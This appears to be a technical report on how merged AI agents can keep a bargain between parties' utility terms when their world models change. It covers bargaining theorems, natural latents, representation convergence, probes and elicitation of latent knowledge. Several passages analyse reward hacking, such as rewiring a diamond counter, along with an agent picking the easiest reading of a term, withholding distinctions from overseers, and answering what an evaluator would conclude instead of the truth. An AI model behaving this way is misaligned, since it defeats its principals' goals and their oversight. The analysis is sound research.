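Peitler and Schlag prove that Nash's solution can't come from any ranking of options that obeys expected utility theory. In Dai's example of a paperclip AI and a staple AI, if each AI's fallback is worth 0, Nash's rule scores an option by multiplying the two AIs' expected utilities. The paperclip project scores 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the staple project scores 0 × 0.85 = 0, but a coin toss between them scores 0.45 × 0.425, or about 0.19. The rule therefore ranks the toss above both of its possible results, which no expected-utility maximiser would do.

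This solves the problem that made Dai's staple party refuse the merger. But once the coin has come up paperclips, the staple party's prospects are 0, so the product is 0 too. An agent that applied the rule again then would want to toss the coin again and again. To make any paperclips, it has to choose its whole policy at the start and stick to it, as Critch and Russell assume their agent can. Since no function of single outcomes can represent its goal, it would also have to store the parties' terms separately and never add them together.

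### When all three senses agree

The three senses of "intact" agree when the parties' original division is still available and gives each of them the same utility as before, and no newly available outcome scores higher on the old weighted sum. The agent then keeps its weights, makes the same division and delivers the same utilities, and there is no surplus to argue about.

A change of names meets both conditions. So does the discovery of the nucleus, if the agent takes "carbon" to mean all carbon atoms and learns no way to make diamonds with fewer resources. The discovery of isotopes also meets them, if both kinds take the same resources and the agent counts them together. New states that score lower than the agreed division on the old weighted sum make no difference, because the agent won't choose them.

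With logarithmic utilities, the weights and resource shares also stay the same when diamonds get cheaper, but A ends up with 200 diamonds instead of 50, so the bargain has changed in the third sense. If diamonds and staples both became four times cheaper, the division would stay at 50–50 with any of the flattening curves. Both parties would have more than they agreed to, and neither is likely to object.

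All of these tests use the translated terms, so they can't detect a bad translation. Suppose the merged agent counts both isotopes together, and 25 of A's 50 diamonds contain carbon-14, which A would have rejected. The weights are still one half each, the division is still 50–50, and A's term still equals 7.07. But by A's own standard, A's utility is 5, the same as it expected from a fight.

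## Can the merged agent keep each party's own world model?

A merged agent could avoid translating any party's utility term into a new ontology by keeping the world model each party had at the merger and evaluating that party's utility in it. Critch and Russell's main theorem, which covers parties with different beliefs, describes an agent of this kind. However, the agent's effective weights change as evidence comes in, and a party whose model predicts badly loses influence.

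### What the models have to share

In Critch and Russell's set-up, each party's model has its own states, probabilities and utility function. The models have to share only the available actions, the possible observations and the number of time steps. Even if one party's model contained indivisible atoms and the other's contained quarks, a single policy would make sense in both, because a policy only turns past observations and actions into a next action.

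For this to work after an ontological shift, the observations have to be raw data that can appear in any model, such as "pixel 14 is bright". An observation like "the detector recorded a neutron" is meaningless in a model without neutrons. Each party's model also has to give a probability to every reading of every instrument the agent will ever use, including ones it invents later. Critch and Russell don't discuss this requirement, but it follows from fixing the list of observations in advance.

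### Weights that follow the evidence

The theorem (Theorem 3 in the paper) gives the rule for each decision. Given the history so far, the agent chooses the action that maximises

w_A × P_A(observations given actions) × E_A[u_A] + w_B × P_B(observations given actions) × E_B[u_B].

E_A[u_A] is A's expected utility from the action, calculated in A's model and assuming that the agent follows its policy afterwards. P_A is the probability that A's model gave to everything the agent has observed, taking the agent's own actions as given. The weights w_A and w_B come from the bargain and never change, but A's influence depends on the product w_A × P_A, which is A's effective weight. A policy is Pareto-optimal, when each party judges it by its own beliefs, if and only if it follows this rule for some pair of starting weights. If the two models always make the same predictions, P_A and P_B are equal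 and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

Before the agent has seen anything, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises w_A × E_A[u_A] + w_B × E_B[u_B], by the same geometric argument as for parties with shared beliefs. The proof then uses an imaginary hidden coin that lands on A's side with probability w_A and on B's side otherwise. The result determines whose model governs the world and whose utility function counts. A policy's expected utility in a world with this coin is exactly the weighted sum above, so the agent faces an ordinary problem with one model and one utility function. As the agent makes observations, it updates its belief about the coin by Bayes' rule, and the probability that the coin landed on A's side is proportional to w_A × P_A, which is the factor in the formula.

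The coin doesn't exist. Critch points out in the companion paper that it ties facts to values, since either A's physics is true and A's goals are correct, or B's physics is true and B's goals are correct. Many people would call this a category mistake. He adds that a person who implicitly reasoned this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world. Similarly, a merged agent that found evidence of nuclei would behave as if it had learned that diamonds matter less.

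### The cake bet

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. An even split would give each of them only 20, so both prefer the bet.

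A robot that applies fixed weights when it sees the cake can't produce this policy. The colour doesn't affect anyone's utility, so the robot scores the three possible divisions the same way whether the cake is red or green. If Alice's weight is below one third, Bob gets the whole cake. If it is between one third and two thirds, they get half each, and above that Alice gets everything. At exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between an even split and giving Bob everything. It could choose between them based on the colour, but Alice would then expect at most 20. Likewise, Bob would expect at most 20 if Alice's weight were exactly two thirds.

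Under the theorem's rule with equal starting weights, if the cake is red, Alice's effective weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5, so the robot gives it to Alice.

### What a surprising discovery does to the weights

The application of the theorem to an ontological shift is this report's own. Suppose the two parties start with equal weights, and party A's model contains only indivisible atoms, while party B's already contains nuclei. The merged agent does three experiments, and each result had a probability of 0.1 in A's model and 0.5 in B's.

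A's effective weight is now 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.0005, and B's is 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.0625, so A's share of the total has fallen from 50% to about 0.8%. The table shows how this changes the agent's division of 100 units of resource between A's diamonds and B's staples, assuming one unit makes one item in both models.

| Surprising results | A's share of the weight | Units for A with √x | Units for A with log x | Units for A with −1/x |
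|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 3.8 | 16.7 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.16 | 3.8 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

A loses its share because it was wrong about physics, not because anyone reinterpreted "diamond". The experiments need not have involved diamonds.

If a party's model gave probability 0 to something the agent then observes, that model loses all its weight, and later accurate predictions can't restore it. If both parties' models ruled out what the agent saw, both halves of the formula are 0 for every action. Critch and Russell note that a policy can do anything after a history with probability 0, so the theorem would place no limit on the merged agent when both parties were most mistaken.

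Some models give every possible observation at least a little probability. Like AIXI-atomic in Arbital's example, A's model might explain any surprise as the work of a giant computer that controls the sensors. If it gave such a computer a probability of one in a billion, A's effective weight would fall to roughly a billionth of its original value. The weight would then level off, since a computer simulating modern physics predicts later experiments as well as modern physics does. But the agent would then pursue diamond outside the computer, which would not help a party that wanted ordinary diamonds.

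Small errors also add up. Suppose a sensor has two possible readings and gives one of them 55% of the time. B's model predicts this, while A's model treats the two as equally likely. After 1,000 readings, 550 of them the more common one, B's model has given the data about 150 times the probability that A's has, and A's share of the weight has fallen to about 0.7%. A merged agent would collect far more data. Unless the parties' models make identical predictions, or their errors happen to balance, one party will probably end up with nearly all the influence.

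### Why both parties would sign

Suppose the agent holds the 100 units until it has done the three experiments, each of which can have an ordinary or a surprising result. A's model gives the ordinary result a probability of 0.9 each time, and B's gives it 0.5. If all three results are ordinary, A's share of the weight rises to 85% and, with square-root utilities, A gets 97 units. A assigns a 73% chance to three ordinary results and a 0.1% chance to three surprising ones.

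Averaging over all possible results, A expects a utility of 8.53 by its own model and B expects 8.35 by its own. Fixed weights would give each 7.07. Critch writes that the players "must" agree to shifting priorities, or they will miss improvements that both want.

After three surprises, A's utility is 0.08. If B's model is correct, A's true expected utility was already about 3.55 when it signed, lower than it thought and less than the 5 it could have expected from a fight.

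Desai, Critch and Russell measured this kind of disappointment in a simulation in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). Their agent moves around a grid with two goal squares, one for each principal. Principal 1 believes that every move succeeds, while principal 2 believes that a move fails 20% of the time and takes the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

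In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first heads for principal 2's goal, then turns towards principal 1's after eight moves. Each success multiplies principal 2's weight, relative to principal 1's, by 0.8, so by then the ratio is about a sixth of its starting value. In a world where moves can fail, the same agent's first move failed. Principal 1's model gave failure zero probability, so principal 1's weight immediately fell to 0 and the agent headed for principal 2's goal.

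The researchers also estimated, at each step, how much reward the losing principal would expect under its own model. Principal 2's estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply, while principal 1 could tell after one move that the agent would never reach its goal. Desai and colleagues warn that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation. After a full merger they may be unable to, which makes the contract easier to enforce but gives a cautious party more reason to refuse the merger.

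Another reason to doubt the bet is that, in the cake example, both people can expect a utility of 27 only because their beliefs conflict. The bet gives the whole cake to one person, so their utilities add up to 30, compared with 40 if they split it. Whatever probability an outsider gives to a red cake, at least one of the two has an expected utility of 15 or less by the outsider's estimate.

In the economics of collective decisions, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that one principle for respecting unanimous judgements leads to an impossibility, while a version limited to choices on which people's tastes agree can hold even when their beliefs differ. Alice and Bob each want the cake, so their tastes conflict and the limited version wouldn't apply to their bet.

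One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues (NeurIPS published reviews, 2018) doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal deal, since they often prefer a fairer one. Two parties could keep their separate models and refuse to shift the weights. In the three-experiment example, this would lower A's expected utility by about 1.46, by its own estimate, and guarantee it 50 units after any discovery. A party with doubts about its own physics might well accept that loss.

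### Averaging the models instead

Another option is to give the merged agent a single model that averages the parties' beliefs. Dai's 2008 message on mergers gives an example where this ruins the deal. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each values the contents at 3 units of utility, and trying a combination costs a dollar, which would otherwise be worth 2 units. Each AI is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

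If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units, which is more than 2. If they merge into an AI that averages their probabilities, the merged AI gives each guess a 45% chance. A guess is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, which is less than 2, so the merged AI tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this and refuse to merge.

Critch and Russell's kind of agent would keep this value, by the parties' own estimates. If each party owns whatever its own guess wins, A's guess adds 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.35 to the weighted sum, compared with 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the other use of A's dollar. The agent tries both combinations. If A's combination turns out to be correct, A's weight also rises to at least nine times B's, because B's model gave that result a probability of at most 0.1.

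However, the averaged AI's decision is easier to defend than Dai's example suggests. Only one combination can be correct, so the two guesses together win at most 3 units, whereas the two dollars would have been worth 4 elsewhere. The merger is still unattractive to each AI, because each is confident that its own guess will win.

Averaging, or linear pooling, is a common way to construct a group's beliefs. For example, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) discusses rules that build each of a group's priors (its starting probabilities) as a weighted average of its members' priors. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study pooling when an agent's goals are part of its predictions. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm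 of that outcome's probability. They prove that linear pooling can't make any member better off without making another worse off. They explain that it amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide for the group, which can badly hurt a member with opposed preferences.

Logarithmic pooling raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them together and rescales the result. It can benefit every member if there are at least three outcomes, but for some groups no set of weights benefits everyone. Like linear pooling, it requires the members to give probabilities to the same list of outcomes, so parties with different ontologies would need to translate between them before pooling.

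### What the theorem takes for granted

Critch and Russell assume that when the parties create the agent, each knows the other's beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. They also assume that neither party wants to change its mind as a result. They call this assumption critical. Critch considers it unrealistic when one party has seen evidence that the other hasn't. The other party might then want to learn that evidence, and might even accept a lower weight in exchange. In Dai's merger, the parties transfer all their information to the successor, but they could still disagree because they started from different priors.

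Parties might also lie about their models. One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought that the theorem discourages this, since a party keeps more influence by supplying a model that predicts well. Critch is less confident and lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems, because a party might misreport its beliefs to exaggerate how much the agent's decisions affect it. The reviewer is right about the incentive, but it doesn't remove the problem of ontological shift. If A adopts B's better physics before the merger, it protects its weight but then has to work out what "diamond" means in B's ontology, though at least it does the translation itself.

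Another reviewer thought that parties might be unwilling or unable to describe their beliefs precisely enough for the mechanism to work. This is a serious obstacle for AI systems whose beliefs and goals are implicit in trained parameters. Critch also says that learning the parties' beliefs and utility functions, instead of writing them down, still needs work.

The parties' models also never change. In the theorem, learning updates the probabilities within each party's model but adds no new states. But the discoveries that cause the most trouble for a bargain are those neither party foresaw. Suppose both parties had the same model of indivisible atoms when they merged. Their predictions are equally bad, so their weights stay at 50–50, and the agent goes on planning for both with that model. If it develops a third, better model, the formula can't use it, because neither party's utility function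 covers its states. A merged agent that followed the theorem strictly would not use nuclear power to run its factories unless a party's model allowed for it.

Even a party that keeps its weight gets what it wants only according to its own world model. Suppose A's model contains just one crystal that scratches sapphire, which is diamond. The agent develops a process that makes cubic boron nitride, which also scratches sapphire, with a quarter of the resources that diamond needs. In A's model, the best explanation is that the agent has found a way to make diamonds with fewer resources. If A's model gave the test results the same probability as B's did, the weights stay the same. With square-root utilities, A then gets the same 320 unwanted crystals as it did under a bad translation of "diamond", even though the agent has translated nothing.

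The formula does prevent the agent from gaining anything for A by deliberately fooling its sensors, because it evaluates each plan for A with A's own predictions, provided A's model represents what tampering does. Any harm to A would then come from A's own ignorance rather than from the agent exploiting it.

### Anchoring an agent to its first ontology

A simpler proposal from online discussions of ontological shifts is to anchor an agent permanently to its original ontology. The agent may build whatever models it needs for prediction, but it may assign value only through the concepts it started with. An AI that developed in a simulation and later learned about the computer running it would still judge its decisions as if only the simulated world mattered. People seem to do something similar. They still care about friends and houses after learning about atoms, and consult physics only when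 they need it.

The proposal has a clear advantage over Critch and Russell's formula. The merged agent makes all its predictions with one up-to-date model, so A doesn't lose weight when its old physics fails, and the agent can use nuclear power for everyone. But the agent predicts in the new ontology and assigns value in the old one, so it needs a map from one to the other, such as de Blanc's φ. Anchoring therefore brings back all the difficulties of choosing that map. Critch and Russell avoid needing a map only because they also use A's model for A's predictions, which is why A loses weight when that model is wrong.

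A more flexible version lets the agent move its values to the new ontology only once it has a mapping under which questions of value have the same answers in both ontologies. This would stop the agent from adopting an obviously bad mapping, but it wouldn't settle whether carbon-14 diamonds count. If every diamond A knew about was carbon-12, a mapping that includes carbon-14 diamonds and one that excludes them could both pass the test.

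## Can the parties choose terms that survive a change of world model?

The parties might avoid these difficulties if, before merging, they choose terms that any later world model can express. The simplest candidates are goals about sensor readings.

### Goals about sensor readings

An agent can replace every object in its ontology and still receive the same kinds of input. De Blanc points out that an agent with a goal about its inputs therefore never faces an ontological crisis. AIXI works this way, and humans and other animals partly do.

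He finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

In a merger, a party whose term measures a signal rather than the effect the party wants can end up with none of that effect. Suppose A's term is the square root of the number shown on a diamond counter, while B's is still the square root of the number of staples. The agent can spend one unit of resource to rewire the counter so that it permanently shows 10,000. A's term is then 100, and the agent spends the other 99 units on staples. The weighted sum rises from 7.07 to about 55, but A gets no diamonds, even though its term means exactly what it meant at the merger.

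The term also keeps its meaning only as long as the counter lasts. Once the agent replaces the counter, it needs a rule for matching the new readings to the old ones.

### Concepts that two models must share

A party would prefer a concept that is about the outside world but that other models must also contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this is possible. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. For example, the temperature of a gas explains why thermometers in different corners of a tank agree.

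A latent variable is a natural latent for two observations if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires the observations to be independent given the latent variable. The second, redundancy, requires each observation alone to be enough to work out the latent variable. For example, temperature is approximately a natural latent for two chunks of gas some distance apart in the same tank. Once someone knows the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives them almost no further information about the other, and either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature.

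The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Their models make the same predictions about two observations, and each agent's latent variables fully explain the connection between those observations. Their concepts may otherwise be completely different. Alice is guaranteed to be able to calculate her latent variable from Bob's, whatever he uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. For example, if hers is temperature and Bob tracks the average energy of the molecules, she can calculate the temperature from that.

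Bob's latent variables explain everything that the two chunks have in common. If Alice can read the temperature from either chunk alone, it is one of the things they have in common, so Bob's variables must contain it. To prove the converse, suppose Alice's variable follows from any latent variables that meet the mediation condition. Bob could use the complete state of the first chunk, which meets that condition, so Alice's variable must follow from the first chunk alone. He could equally use the second chunk, so her variable must follow from that one alone too. Her variable therefore meets the redundancy condition.

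Suppose Alice's variable is the temperature together with the position of one molecule in the first chunk. Her variable still explains the connection between the chunks, but the second chunk contains no information about that molecule, so Bob can leave its position out.

The first half of the proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's concept. A coarser concept like "hotter than 300 kelvin" therefore also carries over, except at borderline temperatures, even though it doesn't fully explain why the chunks agree.

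### How much error the theorem allows

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Given Bob's concept, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

In the worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median (which side came up more often), and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair, and seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. The bias fully explains the connection between the batches, so the mediation error is 0. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. For a yes-or-no concept, that much uncertainty means the best guess is wrong at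 most about 6% of the time.

### Applying the theorem to a merger

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts will carry over to future theories. No published source applies the theorem to a bargain. In that application, the merged agent's model at the time of the merger would take Alice's place, and its revised model would take Bob's.

De Blanc introduced ontological crises with the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms, which are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model. If it instead defines temperature as what separate chunks of a gas have in common, the theorem applies, so any later model that explains why the chunks have this in common must contain enough information to calculate the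 temperature.

The merged agent then doesn't have to choose between maps. If A's utility depends on the temperature, and the new model's variables determine the temperature, every state in the new model already has a utility for A. The agent also avoids the averaging over uncertain matches that cut A's share from 50 units to 14 under the blurred map. But the theorem covers only the meaning of the term. The division between A and B can still change if the agent learns from the new model how to heat the tank with a quarter of the resources.

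### Which terms qualify?

The term "diamond" survives a change of world model fairly well. If someone cuts a stone in two, either half is enough to tell whether the stone was a diamond, so a later model that explains why the halves match must distinguish diamond from glass.

The term "mined diamond" does badly because, if a laboratory can make a stone with the same chemistry and structure, neither half of the stone shows where it came from. The party could compare the mine's records with the dealer's, both of which would show the origin, but its term would then be about records, which the agent could forge as easily as it rewired the counter.

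In other cases no natural latent exists. Two observations have an exact one only if they are independent given some fact that each of them determines with certainty. The heights of a parent and a child are related, for instance, but neither height determines the genes they share.

Parties whose concepts many other minds would also find useful therefore get some protection, while parties with parochial concepts get little or none. A party with parochial concepts could bargain for a broader term, but it might then get something it values less. The term "mined diamond from the northern pit, cut by hand" had a 59% chance of surviving, compared with 90% for a term that relied on one distinction. Suppose A has 50 units under either term, one unit makes one stone of either kind, and a term that fails is worth nothing. Suppose also that under the broad term the agent makes only ordinary diamonds.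 With square-root utilities, A does better with the broad term if an ordinary diamond is worth more than about 43% of a hand-cut one from the northern pit, and with the fragile term if it is worth less.

Condensation, a more general theory by Sam Eisenstat, covers concepts arranged in levels. *A summary of condensation* illustrates it with 36 points that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has one variable for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. A model scores well if each variable affects only the observations it needs to and contains no unnecessary information. If two models have perfect scores, each concept in one can be calculated from the matching concept in the other, together with the broader concepts above it.

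This suits "diamond", which sits below "crystal" and above particular kinds of diamond. But a perfect score requires that a single example determine every variable above it. When scores are imperfect, information about one concept can leak into its neighbours, and the guarantee then covers a wider group of concepts. For A, one of those neighbours might be boron nitride.

### When the two models disagree

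Agents usually revise a model because its predictions were wrong. The theorem can still apply, because it requires the old and new models to make the same predictions only about the two chosen observations. For example, the discovery of the nucleus didn't change anyone's predictions about whether two halves of a cut stone would match.

However, approximate agreement isn't enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, gives a counterexample with a communication channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the channel's output equals its input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. The first agent's natural latent is the whole message, while the second's is empty because it thinks the two ends have nothing in common.

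The two agents' concepts differ by a million bits, but about 50 bits of evidence would bring either agent to the other's view. Fifty heads in a row would be equally strong evidence that a coin has two heads. The sensor from the previous section, whose readings split 55–45, would provide 50 bits against A's model in about 7,000 readings.

The post offers a partial repair that constructs the latent variables differently. The two agents' variables still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. The general version of this bound gets worse as the number of observations grows.

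One commenter doubted that this was a problem, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment could settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and researchers who read it should change their concepts drastically. That seems right for researchers, but it doesn't help A, whose term depends on the old concepts. Another suggestion in the comments was that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and work out which hypothesis is true. Such an agent could at least notice when a term means different things under different hypotheses.

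The parties could also test their terms against several models before merging. According to a theorem in *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, if a variable is a natural latent of a weighted mixture of models and remains one when the weights change, it is approximately a natural latent in each model. The post gives the example of a set of models for predicting share prices, one of which returns random numbers. That model alone would make the test fail, so the parties would have to choose their models carefully. They also couldn't test against a model that nobody has thought of yet.

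### Rare cases can become common

Even when the theorem applies, it fixes the translation only for cases that the shared predictions allow. A diamond made of carbon-14 weighs about a sixth more than an ordinary diamond of the same size. If the old model never predicted such a stone, the theorem does not determine whether it counts as a diamond.

Approximate guarantees leave more room for disagreement. If 12% of cases are completely undecided and the rest are certain, a yes-or-no concept has at most 0.12 bits of remaining uncertainty, as in the coin example. A kind of diamond that makes up one in a million of the expected cases adds at most a millionth of a bit, so the parties could calculate an almost perfect guarantee and still have no agreement about that kind.

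This would hardly matter to an observer, who would almost never come across such stones. But the merged agent chooses what to make, which is why Taylor wanted a map between ontologies to be right almost everywhere. If carbon-14 diamonds took the fewest resources to make, the agent might make nothing else, and most of A's diamonds would be the kind the guarantee barely covered.

### Do today's networks converge on the same concepts?

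Wentworth and Lorell think shared concepts are largely the default in practice, and cite evidence from neural networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes this as the hypothesis that as models grow and improve, their internal representations converge on one that reflects the statistical structure of the world. Huh and colleagues tested it by measuring whether different models place similar data points close together.

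In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. They identified two reasons why larger networks can look more alike by chance. Wider networks have higher similarity scores even on unrelated data, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which researchers can pick the best match. They estimated the similarity due to chance by shuffling which text went with which image, then counted only the similarity above that level.

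This correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models, by a common measure, from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by whether two networks place the same items nearest to each other, the correlation hardly changed, at about 0.85. More capable language models were closer to vision models in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

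If the same held for a merged agent's old and new models, they might well agree that boron nitride is among the things most like diamond. But where to draw the line between diamond and boron nitride depends on distance, and the evidence for convergence on distance is weak. Researchers also haven't settled what the networks are converging to, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

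The experiment in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of a merged agent because its models predict the results of actions. The researchers trained predictors on the same simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or handling a rope, but gave each one a different pre-trained image-processing system. Over ten rounds of training, predictors that used systems based on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, generally became more alike. The one that used ResNet, an older design, stayed different.

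Li and colleagues also joined layers from two trained models with a small adapter, and several of the combinations could still plan. They attribute ResNet's difference to architecture, but its predictor also planned poorly, with a 26% success rate on a pushing task compared with 90% for the reference model. The result therefore supports convergence among similar, capable models, though an agent's models before and after a major discovery may not fit that description.

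### Does a concept survive further training?

Researchers can often find a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, and train a probe to read it. A direction found in one network rarely works in another without translation. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports correlations of only −0.06 to 0.18 between different models' directions for empathy.

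Translating terms from the old world model into the new one helps them survive the change. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used neutral text to fit a linear map between each pair of three language models from different developers, then used the maps to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes.

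Sadeghi and Becker also tested steering, which means pushing a network's internal state along a direction to change what it writes. In 11 of 12 comparisons, transfer weakened steering more than it weakened the probes, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept was almost never the best for steering. A merged agent has to pursue diamonds as well as recognise them, so a test of recognition alone might not be enough.

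Training that continues from the same network changes concepts much less. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. He then applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning system. The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17–35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

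The probes also transferred well on a separate set of 2,474 prompts, but they flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. So part of what they detected was alarming language. If a party had defined its term with such a probe, the term would have survived the change of model with its original mistake.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compares successive training stages of one model family. Two late stages had similarity scores of about 0.85 in most layers, and both differed more from the original base model than from each other. It found only limited agreement across model families. None of these experiments tests a network that has adopted a new theory of the world, so they are at best indirect evidence about ontological shifts. They suggest that parties should worry less about gradual training than about a merged agent that builds a new model from scratch.

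### Checking a term by asking the agent

A party could rely less on guarantees if it could ask the merged agent what the agent now counts as a diamond. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on training an AI to answer such questions. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the AI's own model. The trainers can reward answers based only on what they themselves can observe.

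One of their examples is an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, two kinds of AI would match all of them. One reports whether the code is correct, and the other reports what the engineer would conclude. They differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

The main theorem covers training that depends only on the agent's behaviour and doesn't favour one capable agent over another. Such training may produce the second kind of agent if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, even if the evaluator made none during training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will be of the second kind.

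Suppose A trains the successor on stones that A can inspect. After the merger, the successor makes 50 diamonds, half of which contain carbon-14, and a monitor that A left behind asks how many diamonds there are. A successor that predicts A's conclusion answers 50, because A's instruments would show 50. But an honest successor might also answer 50, since A's word "diamond" doesn't distinguish isotopes. To tell the two apart, the monitor would have to ask about carbon-14, which A didn't know existed.

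Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the developers and the agent share a list of variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. Their result therefore covers a simpler situation than an ontological shift, and a party that wants to check its term faces both the problem they study and the one they set aside.

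The theorem doesn't rule out methods that inspect an agent's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues recommend research on them. A probe for "diamond" trained before the discovery of isotopes would have the same gap as A's word "diamond". Crosscoders are more promising. Tsatsos describes a crosscoder as a method that learns one shared dictionary of features for two models and can show which features are new. A monitor using one might notice that the merged agent had begun to distinguish two kinds of diamond, even if A hadn't known to ask about this, but someone would still have to decide whether both kinds count.

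## Who can settle a disputed meaning after the merger?

The parties could leave the decision about which kinds of diamond count to the merged agent, to a delegate of each party, to a reconstruction of what each party would have said, or to a procedure written into the merger. No published work compares these options for a merger of AIs. The nearest research is the economics of contracts that can't cover every future event, but the buyers and sellers in those contracts still exist after they sign. The applications to a merger below are inferences, and the diamond and staple arithmetic is again illustrative.

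### The merged agent

The merged agent understands the new ontology better than anyone else and has no loyalty to one party over another. But if its designers let it choose readings and plans together to maximize the weighted sum, it will pick whichever reading is easiest to satisfy. With square-root utilities, the old reading of "diamond" scores 7.07, while one that includes crystals requiring a quarter of the resources scores 11.2, so the agent will choose the wider reading whether or not A wants those crystals.

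The agent need not stop at close substitutes. If it may read "diamond" as "stone", and a million pebbles already exist, A's term rises to 1,000 before the agent has made anything. The agent then spends all 100 units on staples and scores 505.

A better design would settle the meaning of a term before the agent considers the resources each plan needs, using a criterion that ignores the score, such as de Blanc's measure of predictive fit. Alternatively, the agent could judge each plan by the reading that gives it the lowest score. If the candidates are "old diamonds only" and "all crystals", A gets 50 old diamonds for certain. But if A would have welcomed the other crystals, the same 50 units could have made 200 of them.

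The cautious rule's result also depends on who lists the candidate readings. If the list contains "carbon-12 only" and "carbon-14 only", the agent has to make equal numbers of both kinds to score anything for A. A's share falls to 33 units, and half of those go to stones A may not want. Adding a reading under which nothing counts as a diamond makes A's term 0 for every plan, so B gets everything.

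The less the parties foresee, the more reason they have to let the agent judge what a term means, but this may make matters worse. *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* models an investor who can delegate projects to an expert. In the model, a less aware investor tends to delegate more projects, which gives the expert a stronger incentive to keep her unaware. A merged agent need not share the expert's selfish motives, but if it scores better when a term is read loosely, it has a similar reason not to mention a distinction the parties have missed.

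### A delegate for each party

Each party could leave behind a copy of itself, or a simpler program, with authority over the meaning of that party's term. This delegate would need enough computation to understand the new ontology and some way to enforce its ruling. Both requirements reduce the savings that made the merger attractive, since the parties had to check Dai's merged agent only once.

A delegate also has a reason to misreport. Suppose A's delegate privately values an easy-to-make crystal at a fifth of an old diamond. If it reports this honestly, the agent makes old diamonds and the division stays at 50–50. If it claims that the crystals are as good as diamonds, A gets 80 units and 320 crystals, which are worth 64 old diamonds to it. B's delegate can do the same if B's staples have a substitute on the same terms.

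| | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both delegates are honest | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Only A's delegate exaggerates | 8.00 | 4.47 |
| Only B's delegate exaggerates | 4.47 | 8.00 |
| Both delegates exaggerate | 6.32 | 6.32 |

Each delegate does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but when both exaggerate, both end up worse off than if they had been honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

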